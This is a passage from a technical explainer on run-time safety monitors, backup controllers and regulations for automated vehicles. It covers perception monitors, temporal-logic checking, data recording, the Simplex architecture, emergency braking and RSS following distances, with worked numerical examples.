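which is negative while the car is safe and reaches zero at a violation. The monitor receives the last three seconds of *y*, the last three seconds of steering outputs, and the weather. A forecasting network then predicts *y* for each of the next three seconds. If any predicted value is zero or more, the monitor raises an alarm.

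The network predicts a probability distribution for *y*, and engineers choose which point on it to use. The median is a middle estimate. The 99.5th percentile is a pessimistic one, which the true value should exceed only once in 200 cases. The best of the four networks tested gave these results:

| Point used for the alarm | Violations predicted | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 62.7% | 88.0% |
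| 95th percentile | 91.8% | 71.4% |
| 97.5th percentile | 94.9% | 67.9% |
| 99.5th percentile | 98.5% | 60.5% |

At the most cautious setting, the monitor missed very few violations, but about two in five alarms were false. A prediction took about 2 milliseconds on average, fast enough to finish before most controllers issue their next command. The monitor also works without access to the internals of the steering network, which helps when a carmaker buys that network from a supplier.

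These conditions were easier than those on a real road. The data came from one simulated track, with one lap in each of 31 weather settings. Sharifi and colleagues trained the monitor on earlier parts of these drives and tested it on later parts. The simulator also supplied the true distance from the centre line. A real car has to measure that distance, possibly from the same camera images that cause the steering network's errors.

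Sharifi and colleagues chose to predict three seconds ahead because a human driver needs about that long to take over. In a second test, with a taxiing aircraft, predictions over 12 seconds were generally less accurate than predictions over three. An automatic brake can react much faster than a person, and the parking system's car stops from its top speed in 0.4 seconds, so a monitor for that system could predict over a shorter time and would probably be more accurate.

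### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model is trained on images and text together, so it can answer questions about a picture. It might recognise dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, Qwen and Cosmos, in the driving simulator CARLA. They drew the car's planned path onto the front camera image and prompted the model to label the path safe or unsafe. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds led to a collision.

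When used directly, the models missed most collisions. Marques and colleagues then added a calibration step called *conformal prediction*, which uses examples with known outcomes to set the alarm threshold. In its basic form, each example of an unsafe path gets a score that is high if the model rated the path as safe. To miss at most 10% of unsafe paths, engineers sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With 856 examples, this is the 772nd score. The monitor raises an alarm on a new path if its score is at or below that value. Marques and colleagues also replaced the model's answer with a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, and gave more weight to examples from similar scenes.

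| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, used directly | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, calibrated | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, used directly | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos, calibrated | 88.4% | 44.5% |

Calibration made the monitors far more sensitive, but they also flagged about half of all safe paths. Only a quarter of the calibrated Qwen monitor's alarms were correct, even though about one in six test images showed an unsafe path, a far higher share than in normal driving. Vision-language models also need a lot of computing power to run in a car. These two have about 8 billion parameters each, while Keser and Knoll's monitor has 1.8 million.

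The 10% limit is a mathematical guarantee only if new cases are interchangeable with the calibration examples, like random draws from the same pool. Consecutive video images do not meet this condition, because each closely resembles the one before. Marques and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the test results, which came close to the target on scenarios kept out of the calibration.

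Some newer driving networks write out their reasoning in words before they produce a trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a run-time monitor that checks whether the two match. A trajectory that continues at full speed after the text states that the car will yield indicates an error. This is another consistency check, and it has the same weakness. A network that overlooks a pedestrian can write a mistaken explanation that matches its mistaken trajectory.

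### False alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check is too high for a monitor that triggers braking, because passengers would not accept a car that braked so often for no reason. At 10 checks a second, the monitor would make 36,000 checks an hour and raise 36 false alarms, or one every 100 seconds.

Dangerous errors are also rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose the detector makes one dangerous error in every 100 hours of driving and the monitor always catches it. There would still be 3,600 false alarms for each correct one. To reduce false alarms to one in 1,000 hours, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only one of every 36 million checks, a far lower rate than any monitor described here achieves.

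The usual remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. Kaakai and Raffi's reason is that a single wrong output should not cause an accident in a well-designed system, but a persistent error may. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion. At 36,000 checks an hour, this would happen about once in 28,000 hours.

False alarms are rarely independent, because the cause often stays in view. A reflection on wet asphalt that triggers a false alarm in one image is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another at the next check. The 36 false alarms an hour then come in runs of 10 on average, or 3.6 runs an hour. A run reaches a third alarm with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so braking only after three alarms in a row would reduce false stops from 3.6 to about 2.9 an hour,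 a drop of only a fifth.

Correlation also matters for missed errors. A monitor that flags 90% of faulty images may flag nine out of ten in every dangerous episode, which would be excellent. It may instead flag every image in nine episodes and none in the tenth, when the vehicle may hit someone. The per-image rate is the same in both cases, so developers also need to measure detection per episode.

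Waiting also uses up braking distance. At 10 checks a second, the third alarm comes 0.2 seconds after the first. In that time, the parking system's car travels 0.56 metres at its top speed, which is also the distance it needs to stop. Uber's one-second pause served the same purpose, and the car covered about 19 of its last 22 metres during the pause.

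## Checking written requirements and recording violations

Perception monitors rely on indirect evidence, but many requirements concern quantities the car already measures or calculates, such as its speed, its distance from the planned path and the length of each computing cycle. Engineers can write these requirements as exact formulas, and a tool can turn each formula into a monitor.

### From a sentence to a program

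Before a program can check the requirement "The car must keep away from pedestrians unless it has stopped," someone has to decide how far away is far enough, where on the car to measure from, and how slow counts as stopped. The FOCETA partners reduced this vagueness with sentence templates whose blanks engineers could fill only with terms from a fixed vocabulary. Software then searched the requirements for gaps, repetitions and contradictions, and helped translate them into formulas.

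Suppose the engineers settle on 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres per second. The rule becomes "always, distance to pedestrian above 1.5 m or speed below 0.1 m/s". *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules. It adds words about time, such as "always", "eventually" and "until", to the "and", "or" and "not" of ordinary logic. With *d* for distance and *v* for speed, the formula is

G (*d* > 1.5 ∨ *v* < 0.1),

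where G means "always" and ∨ means "or".

A monitoring tool breaks this formula into a tree, with "always" at the top, "or" below it and the two comparisons at the bottom. It then generates a few lines of code for each part. At every time step, the program reads the current distance and speed, evaluates the comparisons, combines the results and outputs a verdict. For "always", it needs to store only whether the condition has ever failed, not the whole drive.

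One bad sample is enough for a final verdict of "violated". A verdict of "satisfied" becomes final only when the drive ends, so until then the monitor can report only that no violation has occurred. Rules with deadlines delay the detection of violations. If the brake must act within 0.2 seconds of a warning, the monitor has to wait 0.2 seconds before it can report that the brake failed to act, and by then it may be too late for an enforcer to intervene.

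A formula about the whole car can reveal a violation but not its cause, so engineers also write rules for the components. In the parking system, they can use the longest braking distance and the controller's largest deviation from the path to calculate the distance at which the emergency brake must act. Suppose the controller may stray by 0.2 metres and a computing cycle may last 0.1 seconds. The car needs 0.56 metres to stop and covers up to 0.28 metres during the cycle, so the brake must act at least 1.04 metres from a person standing still. Esen and Liao set limits on the deviation, the cycle time and the deceleration, and each limit can have its own monitor. If the car stops too late, engineers can look up which limit was violated.

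### Scoring a run

*Signal Temporal Logic* (STL) is a temporal logic for measured quantities that change over time. Each STL formula has a *robustness score*, which is positive if a run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The size of the score is the distance from the boundary between the two. A program computes it with these rules:

- The score of "*d* > 1.5" is *d* − 1.5, and the score of "*v* < 0.1" is 0.1 − *v*.
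- The score of "A or B" is the larger of the two scores, and that of "A and B" is the smaller.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.
- "Always A" takes the lowest score of A over time, and "eventually A" takes the highest.

Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian and stops, and the monitor receives four samples:

| Sample | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | *d* − 1.5 | 0.1 − *v* | Score of the sample | Score of the run so far |
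|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.7 | −1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The run fails at the third sample, when the car is within 1.5 metres of the pedestrian and still moving. By the fourth sample the car has stopped, which the rule permits, but the run keeps its lowest score of −0.2.

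The score also shows how large a measurement error would have to be to change the verdict. At the second sample, the verdict would be the same even if the pedestrian were half a metre closer than measured. At the third, an error of 0.3 metres could mean that the pedestrian was 1.6 metres away and the car had broken no rule. If engineers know that the detector can misplace people by up to 0.3 metres, they can treat scores near zero as uncertain.

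The example compares metres with metres per second, so the size of the score depends on the choice of units. With speeds in kilometres per hour, the fourth sample would score 0.36 instead of 0.1 for the same driving. With distances in centimetres, the third sample's values would be −20 and −0.5, and its score would come from the speed. The sign never changes, so the car passes or fails as before, but the size of the score is not a meaningful margin.

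Engineers therefore scale each quantity first. Dividing distances by 1.5 metres and speeds by 2.8 metres per second, the car's top speed, gives a score of −0.13 for the run. Choosing the scales means judging what difference in speed matters as much as a metre of distance.

Even a well-scaled score reflects only the worst moment. A car that spends a tenth of a second too close to someone gets the same score as one that stays that close for ten seconds. If duration matters, engineers need a separate rule for it.

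### Rules for any number of road users

FOCETA used two tools for monitors of this kind. One of them, RTAMT, computes robustness scores for STL formulas, which suits quantities such as the controller's deviation. But an STL formula refers to a fixed set of signals, and the engineer who writes it does not know how many pedestrians the car will meet. For the 1.5-metre rule, the engineer can use the distance to the nearest person as the signal. That is not enough for a rule about individuals, such as "every pedestrian on the detector's list stays on it until they leave the camera's view", because the monitor would have to track each person separately.

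DejaVu checks rules written as formulas, which can begin with "for every object", however many objects there are. The formulas refer only to the present and the past. The tool receives a series of events, such as "detected object 7 at 4 metres", and reports whether the events so far satisfy the formula.

| | RTAMT | DejaVu |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Measured signals, such as distance and speed | Events with data, such as an object's number and distance |
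| Output | A numerical score | A verdict of true or false |
| Number of road users | Fixed in the formula | Any |
| Example of a suitable rule | The car stays within 0.2 m of its path | No pedestrian disappears from the list while in view |

A monitor generated from a wrong formula checks the wrong thing. Awaad, Elged and colleagues, in *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, introduce DejaVu with a rule about obstacles. As printed, the rule requires the distance to every detected object to be at most *R*, which a comment describes as the safe distance. A monitor built from this formula would raise an alarm about distant obstacles and ignore near ones. This is probably a slip in the example, since the rule in their experiment has the comparison the right way round, but no tool would have rejected the formula. Engineers can catch such mistakes by running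 the monitor on a few made-up drives for which they already know the right verdict.

### Violations in simulated driving

Awaad and colleagues monitored Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the simulator CARLA. They used TP-DejaVu, an extended tool that does the arithmetic first and then passes the results to DejaVu. It checks the following distance by calculating the necessary gap from both cars' speeds and comparing it with the actual gap. With the researchers' settings, two cars travelling at 30 kilometres per hour need a gap of about 8.8 metres.

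The researchers then put faults into Apollo's planning code:

| Change to the software or the traffic | Rules that the car broke |
|---|---|
| None | None, in 135 seconds |
| The planner doubles the speed limit | Speed limit, 227 violations in 120 seconds |
| The planner ignores that it is following too closely | Following distance |
| The same fault, and the car in front brakes suddenly | Following distance and collision rate |
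| Both faults, and the car in front brakes suddenly | All three |

The monitor raised no alarm in the normal run and found the expected violations in the others. This is good evidence that the formulas and their connection to the simulator work. But the researchers chose faults that would break these three rules, so the experiment does not show how many unplanned faults the monitor would catch with them.

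The monitor can also record many violations for a single incident. Each of the last two runs contained one collision, but the monitor recorded many violations of the collision rule. It checked the collision rate at every time step, and the rate stayed too high until the car had driven far enough without another crash. In the normal run, the monitor checked the speed 7,255 times, or about 54 times a second. At that rate, 227 speeding violations amount to about four seconds of speeding. Developers comparing software versions should therefore count episodes instead of individual violations.

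The FOCETA partners used DejaVu on a simulated car that reads speed-limit signs with a neural network. One rule required the car to always read the sign correctly and never exceed the current limit. Another required that its speed not exceed a new limit by more than a set percentage for a set time after it detects the sign. In runs of up to 4,001 time units, violations occurred when a sign lowered the limit and when the car's speed swung up and down as it reached a new limit.

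The violations at lower limits are partly due to the strictness of the rule. A car braking at 2 metres per second squared takes 2.8 seconds to slow from 50 to 30 kilometres per hour, and it breaks the rule for that whole time if it starts braking only at the sign. The swings in speed are a weakness of the controller, which engineers can adjust.

Monitors can also check other safety programs. In a third rule for the speed-sign car, the partners used a separate monitor on the neural network to determine whether the sign reading was correct. They also required the car to stay well below the limit when its steering angle changes sharply. In the parking system, RTAMT can check that the shield activates after FuzzOD sends a warning.

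### What a vehicle records

A car cannot store everything its sensors produce. A single two-megapixel camera taking 30 images a second produces about 190 megabytes a second before compression, or 670 gigabytes an hour. A common solution is a buffer that holds the most recent data and constantly overwrites the oldest. When a trigger occurs, the recorder saves the buffer and adds the next few seconds, so engineers can see what led up to the event.

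The obvious trigger for recording is a violated formula. With a robustness score, engineers can also record near misses by triggering when the score falls below, say, 0.3 instead of zero. Other useful triggers are perception monitor alarms, hard braking and shield interventions.

The recording has to contain enough data to find the cause of a violation. Engineers need the raw camera images to retrain a detector or to run a new version on the same scene. They need the object list and the planned trajectory to see which stage went wrong. If an enforcer replaced a command, they also need the original command to judge whether the intervention was necessary.

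The *DSSAD guidance document* from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum for international vehicle rules, describes a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). A DSSAD records the times of events such as switching automated driving on or off, leaving the ODD and starting a fallback response. Around triggers such as collisions, it also stores a continuous series of data on the vehicle's motion and sensors. According to the British transport research company TRL, the times of control changes help accident investigators establish whether the automated driving system or a person was responsible for driving, and the fallback data show whether the driving system followed the correct procedure.

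Choosing a trigger is also difficult here. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, the trade associations of carmakers and parts suppliers, object to several proposed triggers for trucks and buses. They consider sudden deceleration an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for a system that has to keep its data for several months. A higher threshold would save memory but miss some of the events that engineers most want to study.

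Triggers also bias the collected data. If the detector misses a pedestrian and no monitor detects the error, the car saves nothing. Developers can partly correct for this by also saving randomly chosen stretches of driving and having people check them.

### From a recording to a change

Engineers can use a recording to improve the detector. For the animals that the parking system's detector missed and FuzzOD detected, Esen and Liao describe collecting images of animals and retraining the detector so that the next version recognises them.

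Before the detector is retrained, someone has to decide whether each alarm was justified and label the animals in the new images, because the recording doesn't contain the correct answers. After training, engineers have to test the new detector on the old cases too, since a network that learns to recognise dogs may get worse at recognising children. The rest of the parking system stays the same, so engineers can reuse much of the earlier evidence about it. FOCETA used a framework called the Evidential Tool Bus to rerun analyses and update the safety argument after a change.

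The recording could also lead engineers to broaden the detector's requirement, which covers only pedestrians. They might require the system to detect anything above a certain size in the car's path. This would also cover shopping trolleys and fallen boxes, which engineers might otherwise discover one at a time from later recordings.

The third option is to narrow the operational design domain (ODD). The parking system's ODD already lists the road users the system should expect, and the operator could restrict it to garages that animals cannot enter. This works only if the garages physically keep animals out. If the ODD merely states that there are no animals, the car would have to detect an animal to find out that it has left its ODD, and it cannot detect animals.

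### Mining rules from simulated runs

Engineers can also derive a formula from recorded behaviour. In *specification mining*, a program searches many recorded runs for rules that all of them satisfy. Esen and Liao use the simulator's recordings of the position, speed and acceleration of the car and everyone around it.

In a simple form of mining, the engineer supplies a formula with a blank, such as "always, distance to the first pedestrian above *c*". The program finds the smallest distance in each run. The smallest of these is the upper limit for *c*, because any larger number would make at least one run fail. If the smallest distances in three runs were 0.9, 0.5 and 1.2 metres, the limit would be 0.5 metres.

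In the scenario with two pedestrians, the FOCETA partners used mining to find that the minimum distance to the first pedestrian was half a metre, and that collisions with the second happened only when that person was a child. Nobody had written a requirement specifically about children. Engineers can use the rule about collisions to identify a group that an average over all pedestrians would hide.

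A mined rule describes only the runs that produced it, so the next run might bring the car within 0.4 metres of the first pedestrian. The rule about children also doesn't explain the collisions. The first pedestrian may hide children for longer because they are shorter, and the detector may have been trained on too few of them. Engineers can separate these causes by rerunning the scene with the child in full view. If the car then stops in time, the main problem is the blocked view.

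More training images would help a detector that is bad at recognising children, but no detector can find a child who is completely hidden. For that case, engineers could require the car to slow down near gaps between parked vehicles. They could also exclude children from the ODD, but this would rule out most public car parks.

### International rules

The United Nations vehicle forum adopted its rules for driverless systems in June 2026 as both a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). The UN Regulation belongs to a 1958 agreement under which members, including the EU countries, Japan and the United Kingdom, recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United States and China are not members, and they have to write the Global Technical Regulation into their own law to apply it.

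The UN Regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected start date about a month after the June vote. On 30 July, however, the United Nations (2026) gave members of the 1958 agreement six months to object to draft Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) also gives January 2027 as the start date.

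The rules give recordings an important role. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely heavily on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service, according to session reports on the regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs. The working group on data storage also agreed to make recording camera images mandatory. Under draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data are on the vehicle or elsewhere.

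Manufacturers also have to act on what they find. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal on the wording of the explanatory text, links monitoring and reporting incidents to analysing them and updating the system. Esen and Liao describe the same loop for the parking system; here it is part of the manufacturer's safety management.

The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to document that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant situations throughout its lifetime. An amendment adds separate technical specifications for automated valet parking, so a commercial version of the FOCETA system would have to meet both.

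### The American reporting order

In the United States, companies have to report crashes under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. It applies if automated driving was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The order also covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, but with narrower duties. For automated driving systems, the deadlines are:

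| Crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user | 5 days after the company learns of it |
| Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month |
| Crashes with less damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | 15th of the following month |

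Companies that fail to report face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. In March 2026, the order covered 106 companies, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimated that they would report about 5,425 crashes of automated driving systems a year.

The order mainly covers incidents involving physical contact, whereas a run-time monitor can also record dangerous driving that ends without any. The order does not require a report when a car passes within 20 centimetres of a pedestrian, or when it enters a closed lane without hitting anything, as Waymo says its cars did on Highway 101. In a follow-up notice in May, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected proposals to extend the order and pointed out that reports of near misses and successful automated interventions would add to the burden on industry. The order therefore gives NHTSA no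 regular count of how often a shield or an emergency brake has prevented a crash.

NHTSA has a reasonable case for this limit. A crash is fairly easy to define, while the number of near misses depends on each company's thresholds. A company with a sensitive monitor would report more near misses than a company with a poor one and might look more dangerous. But crashes are rare, so regulators who wait for them learn about a weakness later than the developer could. NHTSA can still investigate incidents that don't involve a crash, and manufacturers have a separate duty to report safety defects. The agency also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment on its scope.

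### ISO standards

Engineering standards cover a company's internal work. The older one, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448, from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough. For example, a detector may miss a dog because its training data contained no dogs.

ISO 21448 classifies situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. Developers try to reduce the number of unknown hazardous situations as far as possible, partly by monitoring vehicles after release. The animals in the car park were an unknown hazard until the tests with FuzzOD, after which engineers could test for the hazard and remove it.

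ISO has since published two further documents that Esen and Liao listed as under development. ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, from training data to measures during operation. According to CORDIS, the FOCETA partners contributed their valet parking case to it. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design, verification and validation of a complete automated driving system. Neither is a full international standard yet, because ISO issues these types of specification when a field is still developing or agreement is incomplete. Companies follow all of these documents voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

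## Backup controllers, emergency braking and safe-distance rules

An enforcer needs a safe command to replace the one it blocks. In the oldest designs, engineers hand-write both the substitute and the rule for using it. The substitute can be as simple as full braking.

### The Simplex pattern

In the *Simplex architecture*, an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally drives the vehicle while a simpler controller runs alongside as a backup. Engineers trust the backup because they can verify it. A decision module passes on the advanced controller's commands until one would be dangerous, then switches to the backup.

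*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved the slow one correct but cannot prove the fast one. They have the fast program rearrange the list, then check the result in one pass. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

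A driving command is harder to check than a sorted list because a steering angle is not right or wrong by itself. Sha proposes accepting any command that leaves the system in a state the backup controller can still handle. The Boeing 777 does this with a new, complex normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the secondary controller's limits.

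Faults in the advanced software must not be able to corrupt or delay the backup. If both ran on one computer without protection between them, a neural network in the advanced software could use up the memory and disable the backup.

### When to switch

A car travelling at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to distinguish states that break no safety rule from those in which the vehicle can also avoid breaking one later. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the latter *recoverable*. The decision module must switch to the backup controller while the state is still recoverable.

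A backup controller that brakes perfectly can still fail to prevent a collision if it takes over too late. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 14 metres per second (about 50 kilometres per hour), and its backup brakes at *b* = 7 metres per second squared. The car needs *v*²/2*b* = 14 metres to stop. If the advanced controller holds the speed for a tenth of a second beyond that point, 12.6 metres remain, and the car hits the obstacle at √(14² − 2 × 7 × 12.6), or about 4.4 metres per second. After a delay of half a second, it hits at 9.9 metres per second.

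The decision module therefore has to predict one computing cycle ahead. In the basic algorithm given by Hobbs and colleagues, it predicts the state that the proposed command would produce and accepts the command only if the backup could recover from that state. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the car may hold its speed if the obstacle is at least 1.4 + 14 = 15.4 metres away. To accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 15.8 metres because it would end the cycle at a higher speed. A common shortcut is to apply the worst-case margin to every command, but the module would then switch to the backup at 15.8 metres even if the advanced controller had already started to brake.

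Switching to the backup controller early also has drawbacks. If engineers don't know how well the tyres will grip, they have to assume weaker braking. At 3.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance doubles to 28 metres. Suppose the advanced controller plans to steer around a parked van from 20 metres away. The backup takes over at 28 metres and brakes to a stop before the car can steer around the van, perhaps with another car close behind. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the general problem that quick switching checks become conservative when engineers can certify only a small recoverable region.

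The best-known success of this approach comes from aviation. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, an automatic system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its developers set the timing using a 1995 study in which pilots flew toward the ground and started the recovery themselves when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers concluded that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system would rarely interrupt one. The pilots' trust depended on this, and one said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots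 to turn the system off.

Choosing a backup manoeuvre is harder for a car than for the F-16. The sky above an aircraft is usually empty, so one standard manoeuvre works nearly everywhere, but a car that brakes or swerves may get in another road user's way.

### Switching back, and smoother corrections

The decision module also needs a rule for returning control to the advanced controller. If it does so as soon as the danger passes, the advanced controller may cause the same danger again in the next cycle, and the car will alternate between braking and accelerating. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition holds. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be both safe and stable before the advanced controller takes over again.

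Another approach blends the two controllers' commands. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) weights each command and changes the weights gradually to avoid a sudden transition. Blending works well for two braking commands of different strength, but it can be dangerous for steering. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into the obstacle.

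A *control barrier function* gives a smooth correction without averaging. Engineers choose a quantity *h* that is positive while the state is recoverable and zero at the limit. For the car above, *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*, the distance that would remain to the obstacle if the car braked fully from a distance *d*. A filter then limits how fast *h* may fall, for example to *h* metres per second, so that it falls more slowly as it nears zero. For this car, acceleration must then be at most *b*(*h*/*v* − 1). At 14 metres per second and 28 metres from the obstacle, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 20 metres it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, and at 14 metres it must brake at the full 7. In each cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the advanced controller's. Hobbs and colleagues note that this takes more computing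 than a switch. In the example, the filter starts to restrict the car much earlier than a switch would.

### Emergency braking as an enforcer

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the simplest version of Simplex. The human driver or the planning software is the advanced controller, and full braking is the backup. The decision module only compares the time to collision with a fixed limit.

A fixed time limit suits only one speed. A car that needs *v*²/2*b* metres to stop would cover that distance in *v*/2*b* seconds at constant speed, so the warning time it needs grows with its speed. The table shows what happens with a limit of 1.5 seconds, a stationary obstacle and instant braking at 7 metres per second squared:

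| Speed | Obstacle distance when the brake acts | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 m/s | 4.2 m | 0.56 m | Stops with 3.6 m to spare |
| 14 m/s | 21 m | 14 m | Stops with 7 m to spare |
| 21 m/s | 31.5 m | 31.5 m | Just stops in time |
| 30 m/s | 45 m | 64.3 m | Hits the obstacle at 16.4 m/s |

Even the car that crashes at 30 metres per second loses 70% of its kinetic energy before impact, so automatic emergency braking (AEB) is useful even at speeds where it cannot guarantee to prevent a crash. A time-to-collision limit of 2.2 seconds would prevent the crash at that speed, but at 14 metres per second the car would then brake for an obstacle 31 metres away, which a driver could easily steer around. In a car park, even 1.5 seconds is too long, but the parking system's additional distance limit can prevent such early braking.

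Time to collision also fails to show the common danger of following too closely in steady traffic. If two cars drive 5 metres apart at 20 metres per second, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite. If the front car then brakes hard and the rear car brakes equally hard half a second later, the rear car covers 10 metres before it starts braking, so it would have needed a 10-metre gap. An emergency brake triggered by time to collision may activate only once the crash is unavoidable.

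### The following distance in RSS

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that addresses this danger by requiring a safe gap in advance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that absolute safety is impossible, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others on all sides, cannot prevent a neighbour from driving into it. They instead require that an automated car never cause an accident and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

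Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where its view is limited. If it can avoid an accident without causing another, it must do so.

The first rule leads to a minimum gap between two cars driving in the same direction. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car accelerates until it responds and then brakes only gently. The gap must be at least

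*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*,

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *w* the front car's. The rear car responds after a time ρ, during which it accelerates by at most *a*, and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. Before it responds, the rear car travels 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. It then drives at 21 metres per second and needs 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The gap must be at least 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving.

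Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also define a *proper response* for when the gap becomes too small. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, but must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not start until the gap is safe. The proof that such a car never hits the one in front follows the drive from its start, when the gap is safe. Each time the gap becomes unsafe, the formula guarantees that the proper response will restore a safe gap or stop the car without a crash, so the same argument applies the next time.

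When several cars are nearby, the program can work out the proper response to each one separately and then apply the strictest limit on acceleration. This keeps the calculation fast, and it works because the rules never require a car to speed up for one neighbour while braking for another.

Researchers have also checked the proof by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes RSS in the language of KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, and proves that cars that follow its rule for distance along the lane do not collide. The proof covers the rule and the assumed motion of the cars, but not the detector that measures the gap.

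### How the assumptions change the gap

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking, as these variations of the example show:

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The rear car brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| The rear car brakes by at least 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| The front car brakes by at most 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| The front car brakes by at most 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
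| The front car stops instantly | 65.4 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |

A company could cut the required following distance by more than two thirds by assuming that its car will always brake at 8 instead of 4 metres per second squared. The safety proof would still be valid, but the car might not be able to brake that hard on a wet road.

The rear car also cannot measure how well the front car can brake. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, rather than the maximum of 8 used in the rule, it stops in 5 metres less than expected. In the worst case, the rear car then hits it at √(2 × 4 × 5) ≈ 6.3 metres per second. A detector that overestimates the gap by 5 metres has the same effect.

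Engineers could avoid the first problem by assuming that the front car can stop instantly, but then every car would have to keep 65 metres away. In dense traffic, other drivers would move into such a gap, and the automated car would have to slow down each time to restore it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these numbers, since they determine what every driver may assume about the others. This makes sense, because a company choosing its own numbers would have a commercial reason to choose short gaps.

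### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

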